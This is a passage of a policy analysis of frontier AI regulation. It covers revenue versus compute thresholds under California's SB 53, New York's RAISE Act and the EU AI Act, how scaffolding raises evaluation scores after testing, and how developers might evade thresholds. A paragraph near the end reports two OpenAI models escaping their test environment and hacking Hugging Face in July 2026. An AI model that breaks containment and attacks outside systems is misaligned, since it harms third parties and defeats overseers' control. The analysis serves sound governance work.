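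They argue in part that regulators would no longer have to decide what counts as a new model. A developer might have to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or running. It would report sooner if it made a decision likely to produce a large gain in ability, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new system.

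They also point to dangers that don't come from any particular model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm badly, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. They compare AI companies to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky, and contrast them with drug makers, whose pills don't usually change after they leave the factory. They estimate that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, and the list of those firms changes more slowly than the list of models.

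The obvious weakness of rules that count the developer is that an owner could divide $1.2 billion of research between two companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to look through such arrangements, including the "integrated employer" test from employment law, and that evasion by one of a handful of famous companies would be easy to notice. They are probably right about an owner with two companies, but their reply is less convincing when an independent partner carries some of the cost, such as a cloud company that supplies $800 million of computing in return for a minority stake.

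A statute that sets a spending threshold would also have to say how to count equipment that lasts several years. If a laboratory buys $2 billion of chips that last four years, it could count $2 billion this year, which is over the $1 billion line, or $500 million in each of the four years, which is under it.

According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, which would write binding rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, so lawmakers would still need to decide who counts as one.

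### Hard cases

The first four developers in the table have each trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and offer it in the EU. The last developer has trained three models with 5 × 10^24 FLOP each and sells them there as one assistant.

| Developer | Large-developer duties in California and New York? | Over $1 billion in research spending? | Any model above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with $20 million of revenue that spends $1.5 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
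| Spun-off laboratory with $50 million of revenue that spends $600 million | Only if it still has a large affiliate | No | Yes |
| Joint venture that spends $1.2 billion, owned equally by two companies with $300 million of revenue each | Probably in New York, unclear in California | Yes | Yes |
| Company with $40 million of revenue that spends $300 million and gives away its weights | No | No | Yes |
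| Company with $10 billion of revenue that spends $3 billion and combines three small models | No | Yes | No |

A revenue test can miss a well-resourced laboratory, because investors can fund years of research before it sells anything. New York's original test, which Cooley notes was based on compute spending, would have handled this case better. The revenue test is also slow, since a laboratory that earns $50 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 doesn't count as large until 2028. California requires officials to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition so that it fits "well-resourced" developers, and this case seems a good place to start.

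In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, the venture capital firm a16z defends basing thresholds on revenue, partly because training costs are hard to add up when several companies train the same model in turn. The point is fair, but a16z invests in startups that a revenue test would exempt.

Suppose a company with $900 million in revenue makes its AI laboratory a separate company. If the parent keeps control, the laboratory still counts as large. If the parent distributes the laboratory's shares to thousands of its own shareholders, there may be no one who controls both companies, and then only the laboratory's own $50 million counts. The acts set no percentage for control, unlike the health-insurance law, which has an 80% test. They also don't make clear whether, if the laboratory separates in July, its former parent's revenue still counts toward its total until the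 end of the year.

If the parent trained the model itself and transfers only the weights, the new company may not be a frontier developer until it trains the model further, because it hasn't trained anything yet.

New York will at least have a record of some of these changes. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires large developers there to file a statement from January 2027. If a developer is privately held, the statement must name anyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the previous five years. Developers must renew the statement when ownership of a frontier model changes. A spun-off laboratory below $500 million wouldn't have to file one, so officials would learn more about the seller than about the buyer.

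The joint venture may have no affiliates if neither partner controls it alone, and its own revenue is zero. If joint control counts, the partners' $600 million in revenue makes it a large developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* handles this better because it defines "person" to include a joint venture and a "group of persons acting in concert", so the two partners could together be the person who trained the model. California's act doesn't define "person". In the EU, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider, and its duties don't depend on its size, so choosing a tiny coordinator wouldn't reduce them.

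When a company releases a model's weights, cloud companies might earn billions by running the model, but they aren't frontier developers because they didn't train it. The company that trained it earns too little to count as large. It must produce a basic report, because releasing weights counts as deploying a model, but nobody has to meet the remaining requirements. The EU handles this case better, since the company that uploads a model is its provider, and the exemptions for open models don't apply to those with systemic risk.

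### The case for counting models

Defenders of model-based rules can point to that last case, because weights can be sold, copied or stolen, and the danger goes with them whatever the size of the company that trained the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly agree. They say their approach would be inadequate on its own if dangerous abilities spread to many models behind the frontier, and that they don't have a very good answer for those models. California's legislators made a similar concession in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models might one day need further legislation.

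A compute threshold is also easy to check and spares small developers, as *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out. For some years, such a threshold was in effect a rule about large companies. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could follow the few firms building bigger models by tracking their chips and energy. The paper ties this to the period when bigger pre-training runs drove progress, so the argument weakens as developers find other ways to improve models.

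Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* warned in 2024 that policy without compute thresholds would be impractically burdensome and would punish startups. That is a good objection to testing every model, but a $1 billion spending test would spare startups too.

Another option is to keep applying the rules to individual models but drop the fixed numerical threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation maintain a definition of covered models based on risky capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if dangerous abilities trigger the duties, developers have a reason not to look for them.

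The two approaches can also work together. LawAI, a legal research institute, would pair the initial compute filter with exemptions, tiers of duties and regular updates. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a hybrid in which one model above 10^26 would bring all of a company's risky activities under the rules. That would still miss the company with three small models. A rule covering any company with either a model above the compute threshold or $1 billion in research spending would reach all five developers in the table. It would miss a small firm that downloads three open models from three developers and combines them, because that firm has trained nothing and spends very little.

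## Tools and scaffolding added after evaluation

A developer can also make a finished model more capable by changing only its scaffolding. It might give the model a web browser, let it work longer, or write a control loop that makes it plan first and check its answers. None of this adds to the compute total, and a test score from before the change may no longer describe what the model can do.

### How a score becomes a trigger

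METR, a research group that tests AI models, surveyed developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that most large developers' policies describe dangerous levels of ability and promise certain safeguards if test results show that a model has reached one.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing such a model. A model is "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI would halt its development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), in July 2026 the company treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in this area and in cybersecurity, but not in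 AI self-improvement.

A developer can't directly test whether a novice would succeed in making a weapon, so it uses stand-ins, such as exam questions or practice hacking tasks. It decides in advance what score, called the trigger, suggests that the model may have reached the level.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed triggers. Its first policy tied levels of ability to required safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, keeps the levels but doesn't name the tests that will show whether a model has reached them. Anthropic says it can't yet give specific detail so far in advance. This leaves no score for anyone to stay below, but outsiders will also find it harder to tell when a model has reached a level.

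### A proposed score for the EU

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. Regulators can use benchmarks to judge whether it does. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), written for the Joint Research Centre, suggests how to do this, but the Commission hasn't adopted it.

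They chose six public benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming, fixing real software and machine-learning work. They combined the results with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum on which models differ most. Applied to 33 models and the first four benchmarks, the method gave weights of 3.27 for GPQA Diamond, 2.60 for the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for the hardest level of the MATH test and 1.98 for the programming test HumanEval. To score a model, the regulator would multiply each result, a fraction between 0 and 1, by its weight, add the four products and subtract 5.25.

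The regulator picks a reference model, and that model's score is the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as an illustration. Mistral Large scored 0.94 and would have matched GPT-4o with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA Diamond.

Weak models would not have to take every test. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would be exempt from further testing, and so would one that scored below 40% on GPQA Diamond and below 45% on MATH at the next step. Only the remaining models would take the expensive tests, in which a model works through a task with tools. The regulator would update the benchmarks and the threshold every six months.

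For the tests with tools, the developer would have to provide at least a command line, a way to run Python and a file editor. Hobbhahn and colleagues don't ask for the best possible scaffolding, because the regulator only needs to know how models compare. That is reasonable if better scaffolding helps every model by about the same amount.

In Hobbhahn and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom, far below the same company's older V3, because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. They describe this as a known fault in a trial run. A regulator who had only the score would have concluded that one of the stronger models of its time was among the weakest.

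### What changes when only the scaffolding changes

R1's result describes a model working under a particular token limit. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out the set-up "really just a claim about a testing configuration". The set-up includes the tools, control loop, time allowed and budget. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, by Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, also recommends looking beyond the model to the parts around it.

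Davidson and co-authors argued in 2023 that developers can improve a finished model a good deal without expensive retraining. Researchers have since held the model fixed to measure how much scaffolding contributes.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) gave five models questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The baseline scaffold was a loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. The other two scaffolds made the model plan first, and one of them also had it review its progress. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, while the gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffolding, but the strongest of the three Anthropic models gained the most on these questions.

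The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The baseline also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, so planning may not explain the whole gain. The difference in tools matters less for a safety trigger, since people also add new tools after evaluation.

Coding tests show similar gains. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Pro with the standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). In *AgencyBench* (2026), the same model scored 20.5% higher in Anthropic's scaffold than in a general one, though on only ten scenarios. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a 27-point gap for GPT-4o on customer-service tasks. The gap amounts to four tasks out of 15, and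 chance could account for about two of them.

METR found no such gain. It estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 did significantly better than METR's usual scaffolds. The most likely reason is that those scaffolds were already strong. Starace notes that METR has spent weeks tuning scaffolds for some models, so a commercial product may have had little to add.

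*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also reports small gaps of 0 to 8 points, but one scaffold could use up to 40 times as many tokens as another per task solved. On a tight budget, that difference would probably affect scores.

Scaffolding can also change how models rank against each other. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured the agreement between rankings of the same models under different scaffolds, with 1 meaning full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, a test of web browsing. This weakens the case for a basic scaffold in the EU proposal, because on some tests a basic scaffold may not even rank the models correctly.

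None of these experiments tested weapons-related abilities. The gains probably carry over to hacking, which has a lot in common with coding. Scaffolding helps much less when a model is answering multiple-choice questions about viruses.

### A trigger at 50%

Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Its new model solves 42% on test day, so the developer releases it without the safeguards. Two months later, someone publishes a scaffold that adds 10 points, about what Opus 4.5 gained from Claude Code. The same model can now solve 52%.

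Requiring developers to test with the best scaffolding available stops them from using a weak scaffold to get a low score, but it doesn't help here because the better scaffold didn't exist when the model was tested. It can also be hard to know which scaffold is best. In Starace's experiment, the simple loop was Opus 4.7's best scaffold on the easier questions and its worst on the harder ones, so a developer would have to try several.

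Hobbhahn and colleagues partly address deliberately weak testing. Under their rules, if the regulator gets a substantially better score with the methods the developer claims to have used, the regulator's score counts. This catches a developer that misreports its methods. A developer that openly uses a poor scaffold is caught only if the rules also set a minimum standard, as theirs do.

A second possibility is to start safeguards at a margin below the 50% line. The model's 42% would trigger them with a margin of 10 points but not with a margin of 5, so the developer has to guess how much future scaffolds will add. A margin of 28 points, to match Starace's largest gain, would put the trigger at 22% and impose safeguards on many models that would never reach 50%. The margin also has to allow for chance, since a score of 42% on a 50-task test has a standard error of about 7 points.

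The developer could also retest, either at fixed intervals or after certain events.

| Rule | When the safeguards begin |
|---|---|
| Best scaffold on test day, no later test | Never |
| Act at 45% | Never |
| Act at 40% | At release |
| Retest every six months | Month 6, four months after the better scaffold appears |
| Retest when a much better scaffold appears | Soon after month 2, if the developer notices it |

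A margin works better with retesting, because it then has to cover only the gains expected before the next test. If scaffolds add g points a month and the developer retests every t months, the margin should be at least g × t, plus an allowance for chance. Leaving chance aside, if scaffolds steadily add 2 points a month, the margin has to be 12 points with a test every six months but only 6 with a test every three months, so the safeguards start at 44%. A model that scores 42% at release then scores 48% three months later, which triggers the safeguards a month before it would have reached 50%.

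### What the current frameworks require

The table compares the current policies of three large laboratories with the California and New York laws. The policies are Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements and uses alongside its *Preparedness Framework*.

| | Allowance for later gains | What leads to another assessment |
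|---|---|---|
| Google | Alert thresholds below the critical level | A material gain in ability that could undermine the case for accepting the risk |
| OpenAI | Counts a single round of testing as a lower bound and adds "appropriate safety margins" | Assessment may continue after release |
| Anthropic | No fixed scores | A report every three to six months, or the release of a significantly more capable model |
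| California and New York | Left to the developer | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model |

Google comes closest to combining a margin with retesting. It designs its alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and it tries to test with suitable scaffolding and computing power, but it doesn't say how large the margin is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside rating, scored what appears to be an earlier version of the policy at 25% for how it allowed for later improvements, and asked for more detail on which improvements the company had tried and forecast.

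Google checks for material gains when it finishes a further round of training. Adding a new scaffold involves no training, so it wouldn't trigger that check by itself, although Google can run its tests more often if progress speeds up.

OpenAI hasn't published the size of its margins either. In one example of how it applies them, it treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they were. A model that scored 42% against a 50% threshold might well get safeguards on that basis.

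OpenAI wrote this framework partly to satisfy the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. For each model, it records why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. Google uses very similar language, so both may be following the code. This approach seems good for scaffolding because it applies whether or not anyone has altered the model. If a developer accepted the risk because the model scored 42%, that reason no longer holds once a scaffold raises the score to 52%.

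Anthropic's regular reports cover every model it has released to the public. If a better scaffold appeared for an old model, Anthropic could therefore wait until the next report, up to six months away, to address it. Each report must include test results, but the policy doesn't clearly require Anthropic to rerun old tests with the newest scaffolds.

The state laws leave the most discretion to the developer. Under New York's law, which follows California's, a frontier developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that large developers write their own criteria for what counts as substantial. A company could reasonably write criteria that cover only changes to the weights. The argument that SB 53's loose definition of a model includes the scaffold is no stronger here than it was for the router.

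### Additions by customers

The scaffold in the example could easily come from a customer. On a leaderboard for SWE-bench, another set of software tasks, three submissions combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with epam-ai-run, a scaffold Anthropic didn't make. They solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks, an increase of 23 percentage points, according to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026). Anthropic updated that model without changing its name, so the scaffold may not account for the whole increase.

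EU lawmakers expected something like this. *Recital 111* of the AI Act accepts that people may understand a model's full abilities better once it is on the market and in use. Google also recognises that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing the risk. It treats this as a reason for caution, except with AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does.

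A customer who writes a better scaffold usually has no duty to tell anyone about it. In New York, a company that only builds on other developers' models is not a frontier developer. Under the EU's AI Act, a customer can take on a provider's duties by using a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a company that turns a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants. That rule depends on the new purpose, so it wouldn't cover a customer who doubled the assistant's hacking ability without giving it a high-risk purpose.

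The Act also has a test for "substantial modification" of high-risk systems, which compares the changed system with the one its provider originally assessed. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment. It's also unclear who is responsible if an assistant with new tools starts doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it.

This leaves the developer as the only party likely to retest. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can monitor customers' use, limit the computing power for each request and add safeguards when a retest goes badly. It can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. A retest in month six might show that an open model has passed 50%, but people would already have copies. Developers of open models have to rely mainly on the margin set before release, so it should probably be wider.

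### The cost of retesting

Retesting after every update would be expensive and mostly pointless. Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding scaffold, had 518 releases in 293 days, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Don't Blame the LLM* (2026). Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest $1,000 as a rough limit for the cost of running a benchmark. At that price, testing one model on one benchmark for every release would cost $518,000.

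Most of those tests would show no lasting gain. Daniel Vaughan describes a study that ran the same model on 50 tasks through 35 successive releases of another coding scaffold, Qwen Code. The share of tasks it solved varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant upward trend. A developer that retested after each release would often be reacting to random variation.

It makes more sense to run a light automated test after important changes and the full set only if its score jumps. The laboratories already do something like this when they update a model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes automated tests built to keep up with frequent updates, supplemented by occasional expert-led "deep dives". Google may use lighter versions of its tests to confirm that an updated model is still below a threshold.

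A policy could then list the events that require the cheap test. Sensible ones would include giving the model a new kind of tool, such as a browser, greatly raising the computing power it can use for each request, or a public result on a similar test well above the developer's own. This last trigger would cover customers' scaffolds without requiring the developer to inspect them. It should work fairly well for coding, where teams compete on leaderboards, but much less well for biological weapons, because anyone who found a better way to use the model for that would have good reason to keep it secret.

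## Telling evasion from ordinary engineering in AI

A developer that trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP might be avoiding the American threshold, or it might have found a way to train with less compute. Whether the shopkeeper committed a crime depends on why she made three small deposits. Lawmakers could similarly make it an offence to arrange a training run for the purpose of evading a compute threshold.

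### Why the offence might not work

The main argument against such an offence starts from a point in Dean Ball's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024). Banks generally want to grow, so a bank that stays at $9.9 billion in assets is giving up growth. But compute is a cost, and developers try to reduce it whether or not a law rewards them for doing so. Ball's example is Cohere, an AI company whose model outperformed the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth as many parameters.

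A prosecutor has to prove purpose, and a developer below the threshold nearly always has an ordinary business reason for the size of its training run. The useful question about the shopkeeper was whether she would still split her cash if banks stopped filing reports, and the equivalent question for a developer is whether the run would have been the same size without the threshold. The answer will usually be yes, so the size of the run is weak evidence of motive.

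This argument's weak point is the claim that developers want to use less compute. They want to pay less for a given level of ability, but that doesn't mean they want to use less compute in total. Ball accepts that frontier developers aim for massive scale. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A developer that doubles its efficiency can use the saved compute to train a better model. If it has the chips and data for a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP but stops at 9.9 × 10^25, its choice looks almost as odd as the bank's.

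### Proving the purpose

Internal documents can sometimes show whether a developer was evading a threshold. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises AI companies to conduct a "threshold analysis" to find out whether the law covers them. Careful developers will therefore have a document comparing their compute with the threshold, which proves that they knew about it but not that they tried to avoid it.

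Suppose that in January a developer plans a training run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Its managers read the analysis of the reporting threshold in February, and in March they cut the plan to 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, although the engineers have found no new method. A prosecutor would have a decent evasion case. She would have almost no case against the same March plan if the engineers had reported in February that better data would give the same result with a quarter less compute.

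Outsiders may never see these documents, since companies can often keep their lawyers' advice confidential. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses whistleblower protection as one way to verify compute. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer who saw the plan change in March might therefore reasonably decide to keep quiet.

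Some actions are hard to explain except as avoidance. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, and not cross them until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. One is that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A worse loss figure has no value in itself, so deliberately producing one would be strong evidence that the developer meant to avoid the limit.

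A developer could also get round the same limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which pre-training loss doesn't measure. Kaplan noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5, respectively, on a combined measure of ability. Developers were already moving towards reinforcement learning because it worked, so a prosecutor could infer almost nothing from the move.

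A compute equivalent of the worsened loss is harder to think of. A developer could publish its synthetic data so that the EU doesn't count the compute that produced it, but it might also publish the data to help other researchers. Paying a second company to finish training its model would look suspicious, but the European Commission already counts work done on a provider's behalf, so the Commission wouldn't need to prove a motive.

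A threshold can also strengthen a motive a developer already has, and Ball calls compute thresholds "yet another incentive" to use less compute. At the earlier price of $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100, stopping at 10^26 FLOP instead of 1.5 × 10^26 saves about $56 million in compute. If the legal duties would have cost $5 million, avoiding them accounts for about 8% of the total saving. If the test is whether avoidance was a main purpose, as in British tax law, the developer would probably be safe. If any intention to avoid the duties were enough, the developer could break the rule even though it would have stopped at the same point anyway.

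That broad version would be a bad offence because engineers near the threshold would have to worry about how every efficiency gain might look to a prosecutor, and developers would be penalized for models that really did use less compute. A narrower offence could cover false compute records and sham divisions of a single training run. According to Transformer, a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. This is plausible for hiding a whole run, but less so for picking a convenient estimate within the EU's 30% margin.

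### What developers have done

There doesn't seem to be a study that looks for bunching below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, or any published evidence that a developer has deliberately stayed below either threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos describe techniques that developers could use.

Epoch AI's public data on models and their estimated compute is the obvious place to look for bunching. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites Epoch's figures for April 2025, when about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 and only two were above 10^26. If models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with about 28 for each tenfold increase in compute, roughly three would fall between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 by chance. It would take about seven to make chance an unlikely explanation. Far more data exist for French firms, 1,213 of which declared exactly 49 employees in a single year.

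Most of the compute figures are also outsiders' estimates. Among companies that had released reasoning models when Erben and colleagues wrote, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training or compute. If estimates are off by up to 30%, a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be estimated at anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, which would hide a real cluster.

The errors can be much larger than that. On 2 December 2026, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* put leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. Two days later, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

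The test should get easier if more models cross the thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts about 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306, and about 81 above 10^26. If lawmakers also moved a threshold, researchers could check whether any cluster of models just below it moved too, as the cluster of mergers just below the US filing threshold did.

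So far, there are only individual cases to examine. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. Epoch AI attributes this to better returns from post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. By its rough figures, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training using the new methods could match an older one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

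OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments and more time, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, for *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

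Epoch AI doesn't mention regulation, and the dates make it unlikely that OpenAI was trying to avoid American rules. It released GPT-5 in August 2025, after President Trump had revoked the federal reporting rule and before California's governor signed SB 53. The EU's duties began that month, so the dates alone can't rule out an attempt to avoid those. But by Epoch AI's figures, the new methods saved about $180 million, which is enough reason to use them.

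The Claude models are a better test, because SB 53 was in force when Anthropic released them. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said some of the models took considerably less than 10^26 operations. Those models are unlikely to be cases of avoidance, since a developer that only wanted to escape the duties would stop just below the threshold to keep the extra capability. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, McCandlish's figure includes post-training. One reply points out that the largest Claude models could still be above 10^26.

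Since June 2026, Anthropic has also recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25, which McCandlish expects would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. A company trying to keep its models outside the rules would be unlikely to recommend this. The change could still serve Anthropic's interests if, as David Sacks argues, well-funded laboratories can absorb the costs of a lower threshold more easily than small ones.

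DeepSeek's models were also below 10^26 in October 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). US export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, which would explain this even if DeepSeek was not trying to avoid California's law.

### What a developer would gain

The incentive to avoid a threshold depends on what its duties cost, and there seems to be no public estimate of that cost for SB 53. Besides its publishing and reporting duties, a large developer has to review its safety framework at least once a year, according to National Law Review. The California State Assembly's committee analysis called the bill's approach "very light-touch". Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

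Suppose again that the duties cost $5 million a year. That is at most 1% of a large developer's revenue, since the law counts a developer as large only above $500 million. For the biggest companies, the cost is negligible. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). At 10% interest, paying $5 million a year forever is equivalent to paying $50 million today, or about 0.004% of that valuation.

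A small cost can still change what a developer does if its best training run is only slightly above the threshold, because cutting that run a little loses almost no profit. Suppose each doubling of compute is worth the same amount to a developer, and its most profitable run is r times the threshold. Stopping at the threshold then costs it:

K × (r ln r − r + 1)

K is the price of the compute needed to reach the threshold, about $112 million for 10^26 FLOP at $2 an hour per chip. The developer gains by stopping short of the threshold if it loses less by doing so than it would spend on the duties that apply once the threshold is reached.

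| Threshold | Cost of the duties | Largest planned run worth cutting back |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $1 million | 1.14 × 10^26 |
| 10^26 | $5 million | 1.31 × 10^26 |
| 10^26 | $42 million | 1.98 × 10^26 |
| 10^25 | $5 million | 2.08 × 10^25 |

If the duties cost $5 million, a developer that wanted to use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would gain by stopping at 10^26, but one that wanted 1.5 × 10^26 would not. At the lower threshold, compute costs only a tenth as much, so the same duties matter more. This supports Sacks's worry about smaller developers, unless the law exempts them.

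These figures probably overstate the incentive for the leading laboratories. They compete for a limited supply of chips, so extra compute may be worth more to them than its rental price. A company that has already trained one model above 10^26 remains a frontier developer whatever it does next, so keeping its next model below the threshold would save it only the work tied to that model.

In July 2026, two models OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI had opposed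 the law before, and it wanted a narrow definition of the incidents covered. Still, a company that found the existing duties very burdensome would be unlikely to ask for more.

The incentive would grow if the duties became heavier. If a mandatory test delayed a product by a month, a company that earns $500 million a year would lose at most about one month's revenue, the $42 million in the table. Duties that expensive would give a developer reason to cut back a run almost twice the size of the threshold. In November 2026, California officials recommended independent testing throughout a model's development and a state power to order emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They also recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, which a developer couldn't escape by training a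 smaller model.
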